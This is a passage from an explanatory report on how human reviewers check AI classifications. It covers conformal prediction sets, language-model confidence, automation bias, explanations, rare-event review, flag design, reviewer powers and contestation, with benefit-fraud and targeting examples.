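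If the model assigns a building probabilities of 55% for barracks, 30% for school, 10% for warehouse and 5% for clinic, the list is "barracks or school". If it assigns 93% to barracks, the list contains only "barracks". The 90% guarantee holds as long as new cases resemble the 99 old ones, even if the model is poor, but a poor model will produce longer lists.

The guarantee is an average, however, so lists for converted buildings might omit the correct class far more often. Rare classes are especially likely to be omitted. A system that listed only "honest" for every benefit claim would be right 99.9% of the time, meeting the 90% target, but would miss every fraud. Calibrating each class separately solves this if there are enough known frauds. A list can also leave out an unlikely class that matters. If the building had a 10% chance of being a school, nobody should bomb it, but the list would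 leave out "school".

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether people benefit from such lists. They randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: recognising objects in photos shown for a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in Reddit comments, or sorting names in Wikipedia sentences into types. Some people got no help, some saw the model's top three classes, and some saw a conformal list. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often.

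In all three tasks, people given conformal lists were more accurate than people given no help or a fixed list of the top three options. In the emotion task, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for people given the fixed list. The conformal lists were also shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 classes, and their length showed which cases were hard. They didn't consistently make people faster.

Giving people the lists did not always produce the best results. The model's first guess was more accurate than people with the lists on both emotions and names, and it was right 67.2% of the time on emotions. For some objects the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people with lists tended to do worse than people without help.

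The experiment also didn't compare a list with a single label plus a calibrated percentage, which is the choice many agencies face. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that theory shows how a person should use a calibrated probability, but that it is unclear how they should use a list. A fraud analyst can compare 30% with the retailer's 21% cutoff, but gets little help from "fraud or honest". A list is more useful when it reveals an alternative, such as a school, that would change the decision.

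### Asking a language model how sure it is

Many older classifiers produce a confidence score automatically, but with a language model, developers often just ask for one. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked each for its chance of being right. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser.

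Two models can state the same confidence but differ in accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Sánchez also asked six models questions about financial documents. Every model's accuracy fell, by between 4 and 18 percentage points, when irrelevant files surrounded the documents, as they would in a real case file.

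Confidence is least reliable on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only about 10%. Part of the gap may come from the selection, because choosing the problems with the highest estimates also selects the worst overestimates. A system that flags the cases with the highest scores makes the same kind of selection, so an agency should check calibration among the flagged cases as well as across all cases.

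The format in which a model is asked for its confidence can also matter. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence as a number, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero, so answering made sense whenever the chance of being right exceeded two thirds. Yet when the models had stated a confidence of 90 or more, they passed 27% of the time. The number had almost no correlation with either the verbal label or the choice to answer or pass.

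Larger models may be steadier in the confidence they state. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence changed fairly little when researchers reworded the request, though models with up to 32 billion parameters did worse. The largest model Ghosh and colleagues tested had 7 billion parameters.

Models also tend to favour their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models identical answers, either as the model's own or as the user's. The models gave their "own" answers 16 to 27 percentage points more confidence on average, depending on how the researchers measured it. A developer can use this by presenting the model's classification as someone else's before asking how likely it is to be right, which reduced the overconfidence without any retraining. (Training methods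 that reward calibrated confidence come up in a later section.)

Another option is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. In tests by Ghosh and colleagues, agreement among ten answers was about twice as good as stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, even though its calibration error was higher. Stated confidence had a low calibration error mainly because it stayed close to the average success rate, like the fraud model that gives every claim the same score.

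None of these studies tested benefit claims or target lists. An agency that wants to show reviewers a model's stated confidence would have to test that confidence on its own cases, with its own wording, and retest it whenever the model changes.

### Equally accurate models can disagree about the same person

Two fraud models that each classify 90 of 100 claims correctly can disagree on as many as 20 of them, if they make no mistakes in common. Whether those 20 people face an investigation then depends on which model the agency bought. Researchers call this disagreement predictive multiplicity. The models' confidence scores may not reveal it, because both models can be confident in opposite classifications of the same claim.

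For example, Yorke's eight set-ups for sorting parliamentary questions were about equally accurate but often gave different labels. Some of that variation was nearly random. When Yorke ran one set-up five times without changing anything, 5.4% of the questions changed topic at least once.

A flag could report how the set-ups voted, for instance by stating that five of eight put the case in this class. A split vote is a good reason for a closer look, but a unanimous one gives only modest reassurance. Yorke's eight set-ups agreed on 908 questions, and on 191 of those (21%) the human coders had chosen another topic. All eight used the same model, so they could easily make the same mistakes. An agency that wants an independent second opinion needs a different model or different evidence.

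### Who gets the uncertain flags?

Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways to handle a prediction that is too uncertain. The software can withhold it and leave the reviewer to decide alone, or it can show the prediction with a yellow warning. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when the predicted probability is 0% or 100% and 1, its maximum, when the probability is 50%. Predictions with probabilities between roughly 30% and 70% exceed a threshold of 0.88.

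An uncertainty threshold can affect groups unequally, because a model's predictions are often less certain for people who are rare in its training data. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants with long credit histories and 1,000 recent arrivals with short ones. If 500 of the first group and 300 of the second fall in the uncertain range, the rule applies to 5% of the applicants with long histories and 30% of the recent arrivals. If the software withholds these predictions, a larger share of the recent arrivals must wait for a manual decision that depends on which loan officer they get.

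Showing the prediction with a warning avoids the separate process, but a loan officer may count the warning against the applicant and refuse someone who was predicted, with some doubt, to repay. Sargeant and colleagues cite research in which most human overrides were either no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged.

Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that withholding a prediction is harder to defend, because the lender could recalibrate the model or show a warning instead. Warnings are therefore legally safer, but no one has tested whether they lead to better decisions.

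Equal warning rates wouldn't prove that a system is fair either, because a model that is overconfident about one group gives too few warnings about it, as with the converted buildings that all scored 0.9. The lender has to compare the model's error rates for each group, both with and without a warning. It can also make warnings more useful by including the cause. An officer who reads "only four months of credit history" can ask for payslips, but if the warning only says "uncertain", she might refuse the loan to be safe.

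### Should the reviewer see a score at all?

There is a serious case for not showing confidence scores to reviewers. A score can combine different kinds of doubt, mean different things for different groups, and look more precise than it is. Sánchez argues that systems should link each claim to the document that supports it, because the person who signs off a decision is accountable for it and can check a document but not a confidence score. This argument is hard to answer when the score is a language model's own estimate of its confidence.

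But documents can't replace a measured error rate. In HMRC's Child Benefit checks, a reviewer who opened the travel record would often have found good evidence of an outward flight. She would still have needed a count of past cases to learn that HMRC could confirm only a minority of such matches.

Hiding the score also doesn't remove its influence, because the score has already determined who gets flagged. And seeing scores can help reviewers. In the larger of the two fraud experiments, analysts who saw a score rejected fewer honest customers.

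The system should replace the raw score with a count of how many similar flags proved correct, and describe any weakness in the evidence in words. For the claimant who may live with a partner, the screen might read: "Staff checked 200 flags like this last year and found 120 correct. The tenancy agreement is four years old, and nobody has confirmed the address since." If the model is too new to have such a count, the system should say so rather than show the model's own estimate.

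## When do reviewers catch a wrong classification?

Even when a flag is well worded, a reviewer can err by trusting the system too much or too little. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot missiles killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) traces them partly to errors in the system's automatic identification of aircraft and partly to an organisation that relied on the automated settings by default. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes trusted their system too little and shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that result under extreme stress.

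Reviewers can fail through what researchers call automation bias, which includes acting on a wrong output and failing to act because the system raised no alert, or through algorithm aversion. Expertise alone doesn't prevent these mistakes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted.

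### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

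The researchers expected people who knew a little about AI to trust it most. They scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. After adjusting for other factors, they estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. This rose to a peak of 25% for people with higher scores, then fell to 16% for those with the highest. The pattern fits what the researchers expected, but the differences are modest, and changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake when half the advice is right. Skill at the task mattered about as much. People who got every practice aircraft right changed their answer after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

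Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group did in 9.0%. Those percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

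Military training may explain the gap, but the cadets were also better at recognising aircraft (77% correct in practice, against 52%), and the public had taken the test three years earlier. The adjustment for practice scores corrects for only some of these differences. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested rather than still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the matched public, so a system's track record may be of little use to reviewers who haven't learned to take it into account.

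Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust. If the advice was correct in half the trials, participants kept their answers after about nine in ten correct recommendations, and in many of those cases they had presumably already answered correctly.

### How child-welfare workers caught wrong scores

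Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had much more information than someone trying to identify a partly hidden aircraft. They decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that used administrative records to give most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, the screen also displayed a "mandatory screen-in" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

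A technical fault caused some of the tool's database queries to wrongly return zeros, so workers sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and examined decisions on 11,802 reports.

Workers often noticed when a score was too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the rest. The investigations supported their judgment. More than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores were accepted for services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

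Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label and 57% of those that had it by mistake. This may be partly because a worrying fact in a call or a file stands out, while few documents can prove that a child is safe. Clearing a family was also harder than investigating it because it required a supervisor's approval. Some investigations of wrongly labelled families may still have been justified, since the recalculated score was only the model's estimate.

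Information that didn't come from the score probably made the corrections possible. Workers knew what the caller had reported and could open the family's records, which still contained the correct values. They had also made these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read a file without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers hired later would do as well.

The tool didn't explain its scores. If it had displayed its inputs, workers might have noticed the false zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records. The study can't show which would have happened, because it analyzed past decisions and so couldn't vary what workers saw.

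### Why explanations can make wrong answers more convincing

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations directly with 1,626 online workers, who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so each had a chance to correct the other.

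On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence got 89%. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, they got 88%, which was not significantly different. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, people corrected more of the AI's mistakes when they saw explanations, perhaps because those mistakes were easier to see.

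An explanation of this kind is an argument for an answer the system has already chosen, and software can usually produce one even when the answer is wrong. Suppose a review praises a beer's colour and then complains at length about its taste. If the AI wrongly classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise, a hurried reader may never reach the complaint.

An explanation that makes reviewers accept more flags does more harm when fewer of the flags are right. Suppose it makes them accept an extra 10% of the right flags and an extra 10% of the wrong ones. If 900 of 1,000 flags are right, reviewers accept 90 more right flags and 10 more wrong ones. In the worked example of benefit fraud, only about 80 of 1,000 flags are right, so reviewers would accept about 8 more right flags and 92 more wrong ones. An explanation that works well for a reliable classifier could therefore do serious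 damage in a fraud office.

Language models can write explanations that are much more persuasive than a few highlighted words. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only a prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations from a language model increased reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and sometimes more. People who saw persuasive explanations also took longer to respond, and fewer of them beat the AI's accuracy.

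*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a much better result on LSAT questions.

| What people saw | Agreed when AI was right | Recovered when AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

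These figures imply that the AI alone was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only its answer did worse than that, while people who read the language model's explanation did better. These readers also rated that explanation most favourably, but they left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

The two studies may disagree because their tasks differ. A careful reader can find the flaw in an argument about an LSAT question because the question contains everything needed to test the argument. But a benefits file may lack the fact that would clear the claimant, in which case even careful reading can't separate a good argument from a bad one.

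Linking to evidence can help reviewers catch a wrong classification. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites research in which explanations raised reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could verify reduced reliance on the wrong ones. But studies cited in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that few people inspect the sources.

Reviewers are more likely to use the evidence when checking it is the task itself. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for court cases in which the person being sued never responds, so nobody on that side points out mistakes. For each legal requirement, the tool gave reviewers citations to the case documents. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. Errors about the debtor's address fell by 48%, and errors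 about the balance when the lender wrote off the debt fell by 62%. Reviewers can often answer narrow questions like these by reading a particular line in a document.

### When true cases or errors are rare

People miss a larger share of what they're looking for when it rarely appears. Researchers have found this low-prevalence effect in airport security and breast cancer screening. People who rarely see a target demand stronger evidence before reporting one, and they stop searching sooner.

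In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. A majority vote made the problem worse, because a group tends to repeat an error that most of its members make. An agency therefore can't assume that a second or third reviewer will catch what the first one missed.

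Some of this caution is reasonable, because the students knew how common cancerous cells were, and a doubtful cell is less likely to be cancerous when cancer is rare. But it is dangerous when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

The rare item a reviewer needs to catch may be a true case or a system error. In the benefit fraud example, most flags are false, so the reviewer may get used to clearing claimants and clear a real fraudster. On a target list where most labels are right, she may get used to approving them and miss the mislabeled school. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

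A more accurate system can be safer even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one system misclassifies 10% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, while another misclassifies 2% and reviewers catch 30%. After review, 4% of the first system's cases are still wrong, compared with 1.4% of the second's. However, reviewers provide much less protection with the second system than their record with the first would suggest.

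Epping and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect in a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling app. One in five unlabelled cells was cancerous. The app planted test images with known answers among the unlabelled ones and gave users feedback on the test images. When the test images had the same low rate of cancer, users missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells. When half the test images were cancerous, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

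Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. With the low-rate feedback, combining nine yes-or-no answers still missed about 28% of cancerous cells. The researchers averaged nine probability estimates and used images with known answers to correct the users' tendency to guess too low. This cut misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. An agency with several reviewers per case could copy this method if it had enough past cases with reliable answers.

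Another experiment found almost the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Average accuracy was 75% when the two types were equally common, but about 65% when one type made up 90% of the images. The extra mistakes were on the common type. People recognised 79% of smooth galaxies when they were rare, 72% when half the images were smooth, and 62% when nearly all were.

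Pesenti and colleagues think that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. The results may differ from those of the blood-cell experiment because the students there knew the real mix, while nobody had told these participants. A fraud reviewer who has just cleared fifteen claimants might refuse the next because she feels a fraudster is due. Telling her how often similar flags prove correct could prevent this. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that the mix may be uneven, but they didn't test such a warning.

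Systems that leave hard cases to people can create such lopsided queues. When the researchers made one class of tweets rare in the training data, that class made up about 90% of the tweets the systems left to humans. A moderator's accuracy on an ordinary mix of posts may therefore be a poor guide to her accuracy on the posts the systems send her.

### Too little time and too many cases

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance on automated advice. In the aircraft experiment, participants changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had shorter time limits and more heavily obscured aircraft, so the result can't separate the effect of time from that of missing information. It can't establish a minimum safe review time either.

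The question also matters. Seven seconds may be enough to compare the shape of a wing with a diagram, but the 20 seconds reported for Lavender would not be enough to find out why a man's phone contacts looked suspicious. (Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.)

A large number of flags creates time pressure even if nobody sets a deadline. The review rule in Yorke's test sent about 11 labels to a human under one set-up and 492 under another. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer could spend almost 44 minutes on each of the 11, but less than a minute on each of the 492. The people who choose a model's settings may decide how carefully a reviewer can check its output, perhaps without realising it.

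### Do pauses and counterarguments help?

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three designs meant to make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. The 199 online participants were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with simply displaying a suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others.

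Judging first has a clear advantage because the reviewer records a view that the system hasn't influenced. The main drawback is that she must examine even the easy cases properly. In the larger fraud-analyst trial, decisions without a score took about 50% longer than decisions with one, partly because of extra referrals. Reviewers may also stick to a wrong first answer. The aircraft experiments can't show whether judging first helps, because every participant did it.

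A forced pause is easier to add, but it can waste time. A 30-second wait on each of the 10,890 flags in the benefit fraud example would take about 91 hours, and a reviewer with nothing new to read might check her email during each wait. A pause is probably more useful if she has a specific document to read.

*PaperTrail* describes research on other ways to discourage blind agreement. Marking uncertain words in an answer or withholding the direct answer reduced over-reliance but often took more time. Neither reliably helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, perhaps because people who become more suspicious also reject good advice. A simple disclaimer that stayed on the screen could be effective.

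Tim Miller, a computer scientist, has proposed a larger change called "evaluative AI". The system would give evidence for and against each option and leave the reviewer to weigh it. She would have no recommendation to defer to, and she would see the facts that a one-sided explanation leaves out.

The closest experimental evidence is mixed. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), some participants read arguments that a language model had written for both possible answers. When the model's own guess was wrong, these participants were more accurate than people who hadn't seen the arguments. That result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. The experiment also found no evidence that people working with the model were more accurate than the model alone.

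Doubting the AI's answer isn't enough if the reviewer can't work out the right one. Bansal and colleagues highlighted the evidence for the AI's top two answers, but people were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's confidence, and they rated these explanations especially low. The researchers also tested a version that showed evidence for both answers only when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy still didn't improve.

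Users' opinions are a poor guide to which design works, so an agency that chose its review screen by asking staff which one they preferred could easily choose the wrong one. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw evidence chosen by an expert found the AI helpful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, yet the evidence did not significantly improve accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues found that people disliked the designs that best protected them from relying too much on the AI.

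### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that many rules requiring human oversight depend on abilities that reviewers may not have. As Yorke summarises the argument, assumptions about these abilities need empirical support. *Streamlining Software Reviews* (2024) gives an example from the manual for COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. According to the manual, the algorithm can make mistakes and staff should override it where appropriate. But staff can follow that advice only if they can tell which scores are wrong.

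Green also objects that such rules can do harm by "legitimizing the use of faulty and controversial algorithms". Officials who believe that a reviewer will catch the mistakes may approve a system they would otherwise have rejected. The physicians' failure to catch most of the planted errors supports Green's argument, as do the experiments in which explanations made people accept more wrong answers.

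The best reply comes from a randomised trial in child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports the trial, which had a sample of 4,681 in a US county where teams of about five social workers decide which families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could consult a risk score similar to Allegheny's, and did so in at least 73% of those decisions. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in that group, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same.

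The teams didn't simply follow the score or investigate more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score drew their attention to information the model lacked, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the tool than the algorithm would have done alone. That comparison is less certain than the trial's main result, because no cases were decided by the algorithm alone.

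Human review can work, and the successful cases suggest some of the conditions it needs. The social workers had relevant information that the score didn't contain, experience in interpreting it, and the authority to disagree. Reviewers of default judgments could check each requirement against documents. HMRC's Child Benefit scheme lost its experienced staff and its early payroll check between its pilot and its first full rollout, yet both would satisfy an oversight rule that requires only "a human reviewer".

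Much of Green's criticism still holds under this reply, since few offices can assume they meet these conditions. The conditions also give agencies something specific to prove before they count a reviewer as a safeguard. If a fraud office has one reviewer for 10,890 flags, training her won't give her enough hours to read the files. The office can hire more reviewers or flag fewer people. If it can do neither, it shouldn't stop anyone's payments based on her approval.

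## What should a flag contain, and what should the reviewer be able to do with it?

Reviewers catch more mistakes when they have specific facts to check, and a flag can supply those facts. Suppose the claimant whom the software has classed as living with a partner is in an EU country, and the man named with her on the tenancy agreement is called Mr Berg. In December 2026, the agency could send its reviewer either of the flags below. The poor one reads, in full, "High risk: 0.93".

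| Field | Poor flag | Full flag |
|---|---|---|
| Class and definition | High risk | Living with a partner, meaning that two people share a home and household costs as a couple. Housemates don't count. |
| Proposed action | | Cut her monthly payment from €900 to €620 from 1 January 2027. |
| Decisive evidence | | Tenancy agreement naming her and Mr Berg, signed on 20 November 2022. She sent it with her first claim. |
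| Evidence against | | She wrote on her renewal form of 3 September 2026 that she lives alone. The electricity account is in her name only. |
| Likeliest innocent explanation (judgment) | | Mr Berg moved out and the landlord never issued a new agreement. |
| Uncertainty | 0.93 | Staff checked 200 similar flags last year and found 120 correct. |
| Not checked | | Nobody has searched the population register for Mr Berg's current address or asked the claimant. |
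| What would change the classification | | Proof that Mr Berg lives elsewhere, or that the two were only ever housemates. |
| Deadline (judgment) | | 18 December. If nobody decides by then, her payments continue unchanged. |

The word "judgment" marks the fields that rest on judgment alone.

The reviewer can ask what the risk is and what 0.93 measures, but the poor flag contains no statement about the claimant that she could disprove. If she suspects a mistake, she has to work out the agency's argument from the whole file before she can dispute it.

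With the full flag, she can object that an agreement from 2022 is poor evidence of who lives there now. She can question the definition if the two have separated but still split the rent. She can also accept everything and still object to taking €280 a month before anyone has phoned the person. She can even dispute the uncertainty line, because a 60% success rate is too high for this flag if most of the 200 checked flags relied on recent agreements.

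### Why these fields?

Of the things a flag could contain, the source and date of the evidence have the best support. In the experiment on default judgments, reviewers who got citations to the case documents were faster and more accurate, and Minab shows the risk of relying on old labels. Naming the source also helps the claimant here, because it shows that she sent in the agreement herself and so was evidently not hiding Mr Berg in 2022.

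Past failures justify several other fields. A line stating that nobody had checked payroll records might have made HMRC's staff hesitate before suspending families' payments. American targeting rules similarly require staff to record a missing vote. The reviewer needs to see the proposed action because confirming a trivial error can lead to a ruinous repayment demand, as happened to parents in the Netherlands. She also needs the definition because people can agree on the facts and still disagree about who fits the category, as with "Hamas operative" in Gaza.

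Experiments give only mixed support for listing the evidence against a classification, but the field is worth having because a reviewer can't weigh the renewal form if she doesn't know it exists. The line on what would change the classification has a precedent in US intelligence, where analysts already name developments that would change their judgments, where appropriate. The line also gives the reviewer a task, in this case searching the population register.

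Including an innocent explanation in the flag is riskier. It can help, because some of the families HMRC suspected had come home through the Republic of Ireland, which a reviewer in an office in England might not think of. But a reviewer could also rule out the one explanation on her screen and stop looking. If Mr Berg was a housemate who still lives there, a flag that mentions only a move could mislead her. The deadline is also a matter of judgment, because the experiments on reviewers don't indicate how long it should be.

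### Five things the reviewer should be able to do

Noticing a mistake achieves little if the screen offers only "approve" and "close".

| Power | When she might use it | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The register shows that Mr Berg moved away in 2023 | Payments continue, and she records the reason |
| Reclassify | The two are housemates | The file gets the right class, with whatever consequences that class has |
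| Ask for evidence | Nothing recent shows who lives in the flat | Someone phones the claimant, and the deadline moves |
| Hold the action | An answer won't arrive before 1 January | The payment system leaves the old amount in place |
| Escalate | He stays three nights a week, and the rules don't cover that | Whoever sets the rules decides, and other reviewers get the answer |

Reclassifying prevents repeat flags. If the reviewer only rejects the flag, the file still shows two adults at one address with no explanation, so the software may flag the claimant again next month.

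Escalation should also cover faults that affect many cases. A reviewer who sees the tenth flag in a week based on an expired agreement should be able to ask for a pause on all such flags. Otherwise she will correct the same fault one claimant at a time, while a colleague may be approving other flags that contain it.

These powers also have to be about as easy to use as approval. Allegheny County requires a supervisor to sign off before a family with a mandatory label can be cleared, which may be defensible when a child's life is at risk. That requirement would be hard to defend in the tenancy case, where an agency could instead require one sentence of reasons for either answer.

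### What happens if nobody answers?

Suppose the agency raises 1,000 flags like the full one, and reviewers haven't reached 300 of them by the deadline. If 60% of those 300 are right, 180 of the claimants live with a partner and 120 don't. Cutting all 300 payments would wrongly take €33,600 a month from the 120. Continuing all 300 payments would overpay the other 180 by €50,400 a month.

In euros alone, the automatic cut looks better, but continuing payments is better if a euro wrongly withheld does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a euro overpaid (180 divided by 120). For people on low incomes it very probably does, because the agency can recover an overpayment in instalments, while a claimant who is €280 short may miss her rent. Continuing payments also gives the agency a reason to hire reviewers, because a backlog then costs it money, whereas under automatic cuts a backlog saves it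 money.

When no one answers a flag, a reasonable general rule is to default to whichever outcome is easier to undo and, if neither can be undone, to make sure a person decides in time. Under that rule, an unreviewed military target stays off the strike list. Doing nothing is sometimes unsafe, so if a model flags a message from a claimant who may be at risk of harm and no one responds, the flag should go to someone on duty.

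The claimant's silence shouldn't count as evidence against her, because it may only mean that the agency hasn't reached her, as in Michigan.

Whatever default applies when the deadline expires, the file should record that no review took place. If the software records an approval instead, a later reader will believe that somebody checked, and the case may return to the model as a confirmed example.

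### Correcting the record and similar cases

Suppose the reviewer searches the register, finds that Mr Berg moved to another city in 2023, and rejects the flag. The tenancy record still lists both names, so next month the software may read it again, or the housing department may copy it and reach the same wrong conclusion. The analyst who noticed the school in Minab had the same problem, because the 2019 note never reached the official database.

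When a reviewer rejects a categorization because it relies on a wrong or outdated fact, the system should automatically send a correction request to whoever owns the record. The request should include the evidence and a deadline for the owner to accept or refuse it, and the reviewer should be able to see the answer. Departments that copied the old entry should get the correction too. The owner should add the date Mr Berg left rather than delete the agreement, which was accurate in 2022. Keeping the history also makes a mistaken correction easier to reverse.

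The agency then has to find out who else the same fault affected. If Mr Berg claims benefits in his new city, the software may have classed him as living with a partner too, and his reviewer may have approved the cut. The agency also has to check all the other claimants whom the software classed as couples because of an old agreement.

An agency that waited for those people to complain would miss many of them. When Michigan reviewed the cases of people who had not appealed, it reversed about 70% of the fraud findings. Reopening every old case is expensive, so an agency might begin with a random sample. If it checks 50 of 400 similar decisions and 20 are wrong, it should reopen the rest. If it finds no errors, some of the 400 could still be wrong, but a letter inviting people to request a review may be enough.

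### The claimant's challenge

The people affected by a classification, as well as the reviewer, may want to dispute it. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) distinguishes "contestability", which lets expert users question a system and give it feedback so that decisions improve, from "contestation", which lets the people affected appeal. Contestation requires enough information and a working appeals process, but the people appealing may never need to use the software.

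The reviewer and the claimant also know different things. The reviewer can search the register and see how often similar flags were right. The claimant knows that Mr Berg left after an argument in March 2023 and that the landlord ignored her emails about a new agreement. She also has far more to lose, and less reason than an official to assume the software is right. She therefore needs the right to answer even if the internal review is careful. The review is still needed alongside her right to appeal, because by the time she appeals she may already have lost a month's money.

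*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. The paper points out that when a human makes a decision using a model's recommendation, the person affected must also understand how the human used it. The claimant's letter should therefore include the reviewer's reason as well as the evidence in the flag. The paper adds that knowing how uncertain the model was can help a person's case. If this claimant learned that 80 of 200 similar flags had been wrong, she could fairly ask why nobody phoned her.

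Some objections come too late if people can raise them only after an individual decision. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) discusses the legal scholar Marco Almada's call for "contestability by design", in which a representative sample of the people concerned help design the system. Claimants could have told the agency that housemates often sign one agreement and that landlords seldom replace it when somebody leaves. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) quotes a definition from Alfrink and colleagues that goes further, under which a contestable system stays open to human intervention throughout its life. This openness matters most for disputes about how a class is defined.

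Even with transparency, people need a standard for judging a challenge. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) proposes giving every contestable system a formal specification, an unambiguous statement of the constraints that each part must meet. One constraint might be that no cut may rest solely on a document more than a year old. The flag against this claimant would violate that constraint, so she could win her challenge without proving where Mr Berg lives. But a specification helps only with the errors its writers foresaw, and it can itself contain a bad definition of "partner".

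### When a score is already a decision
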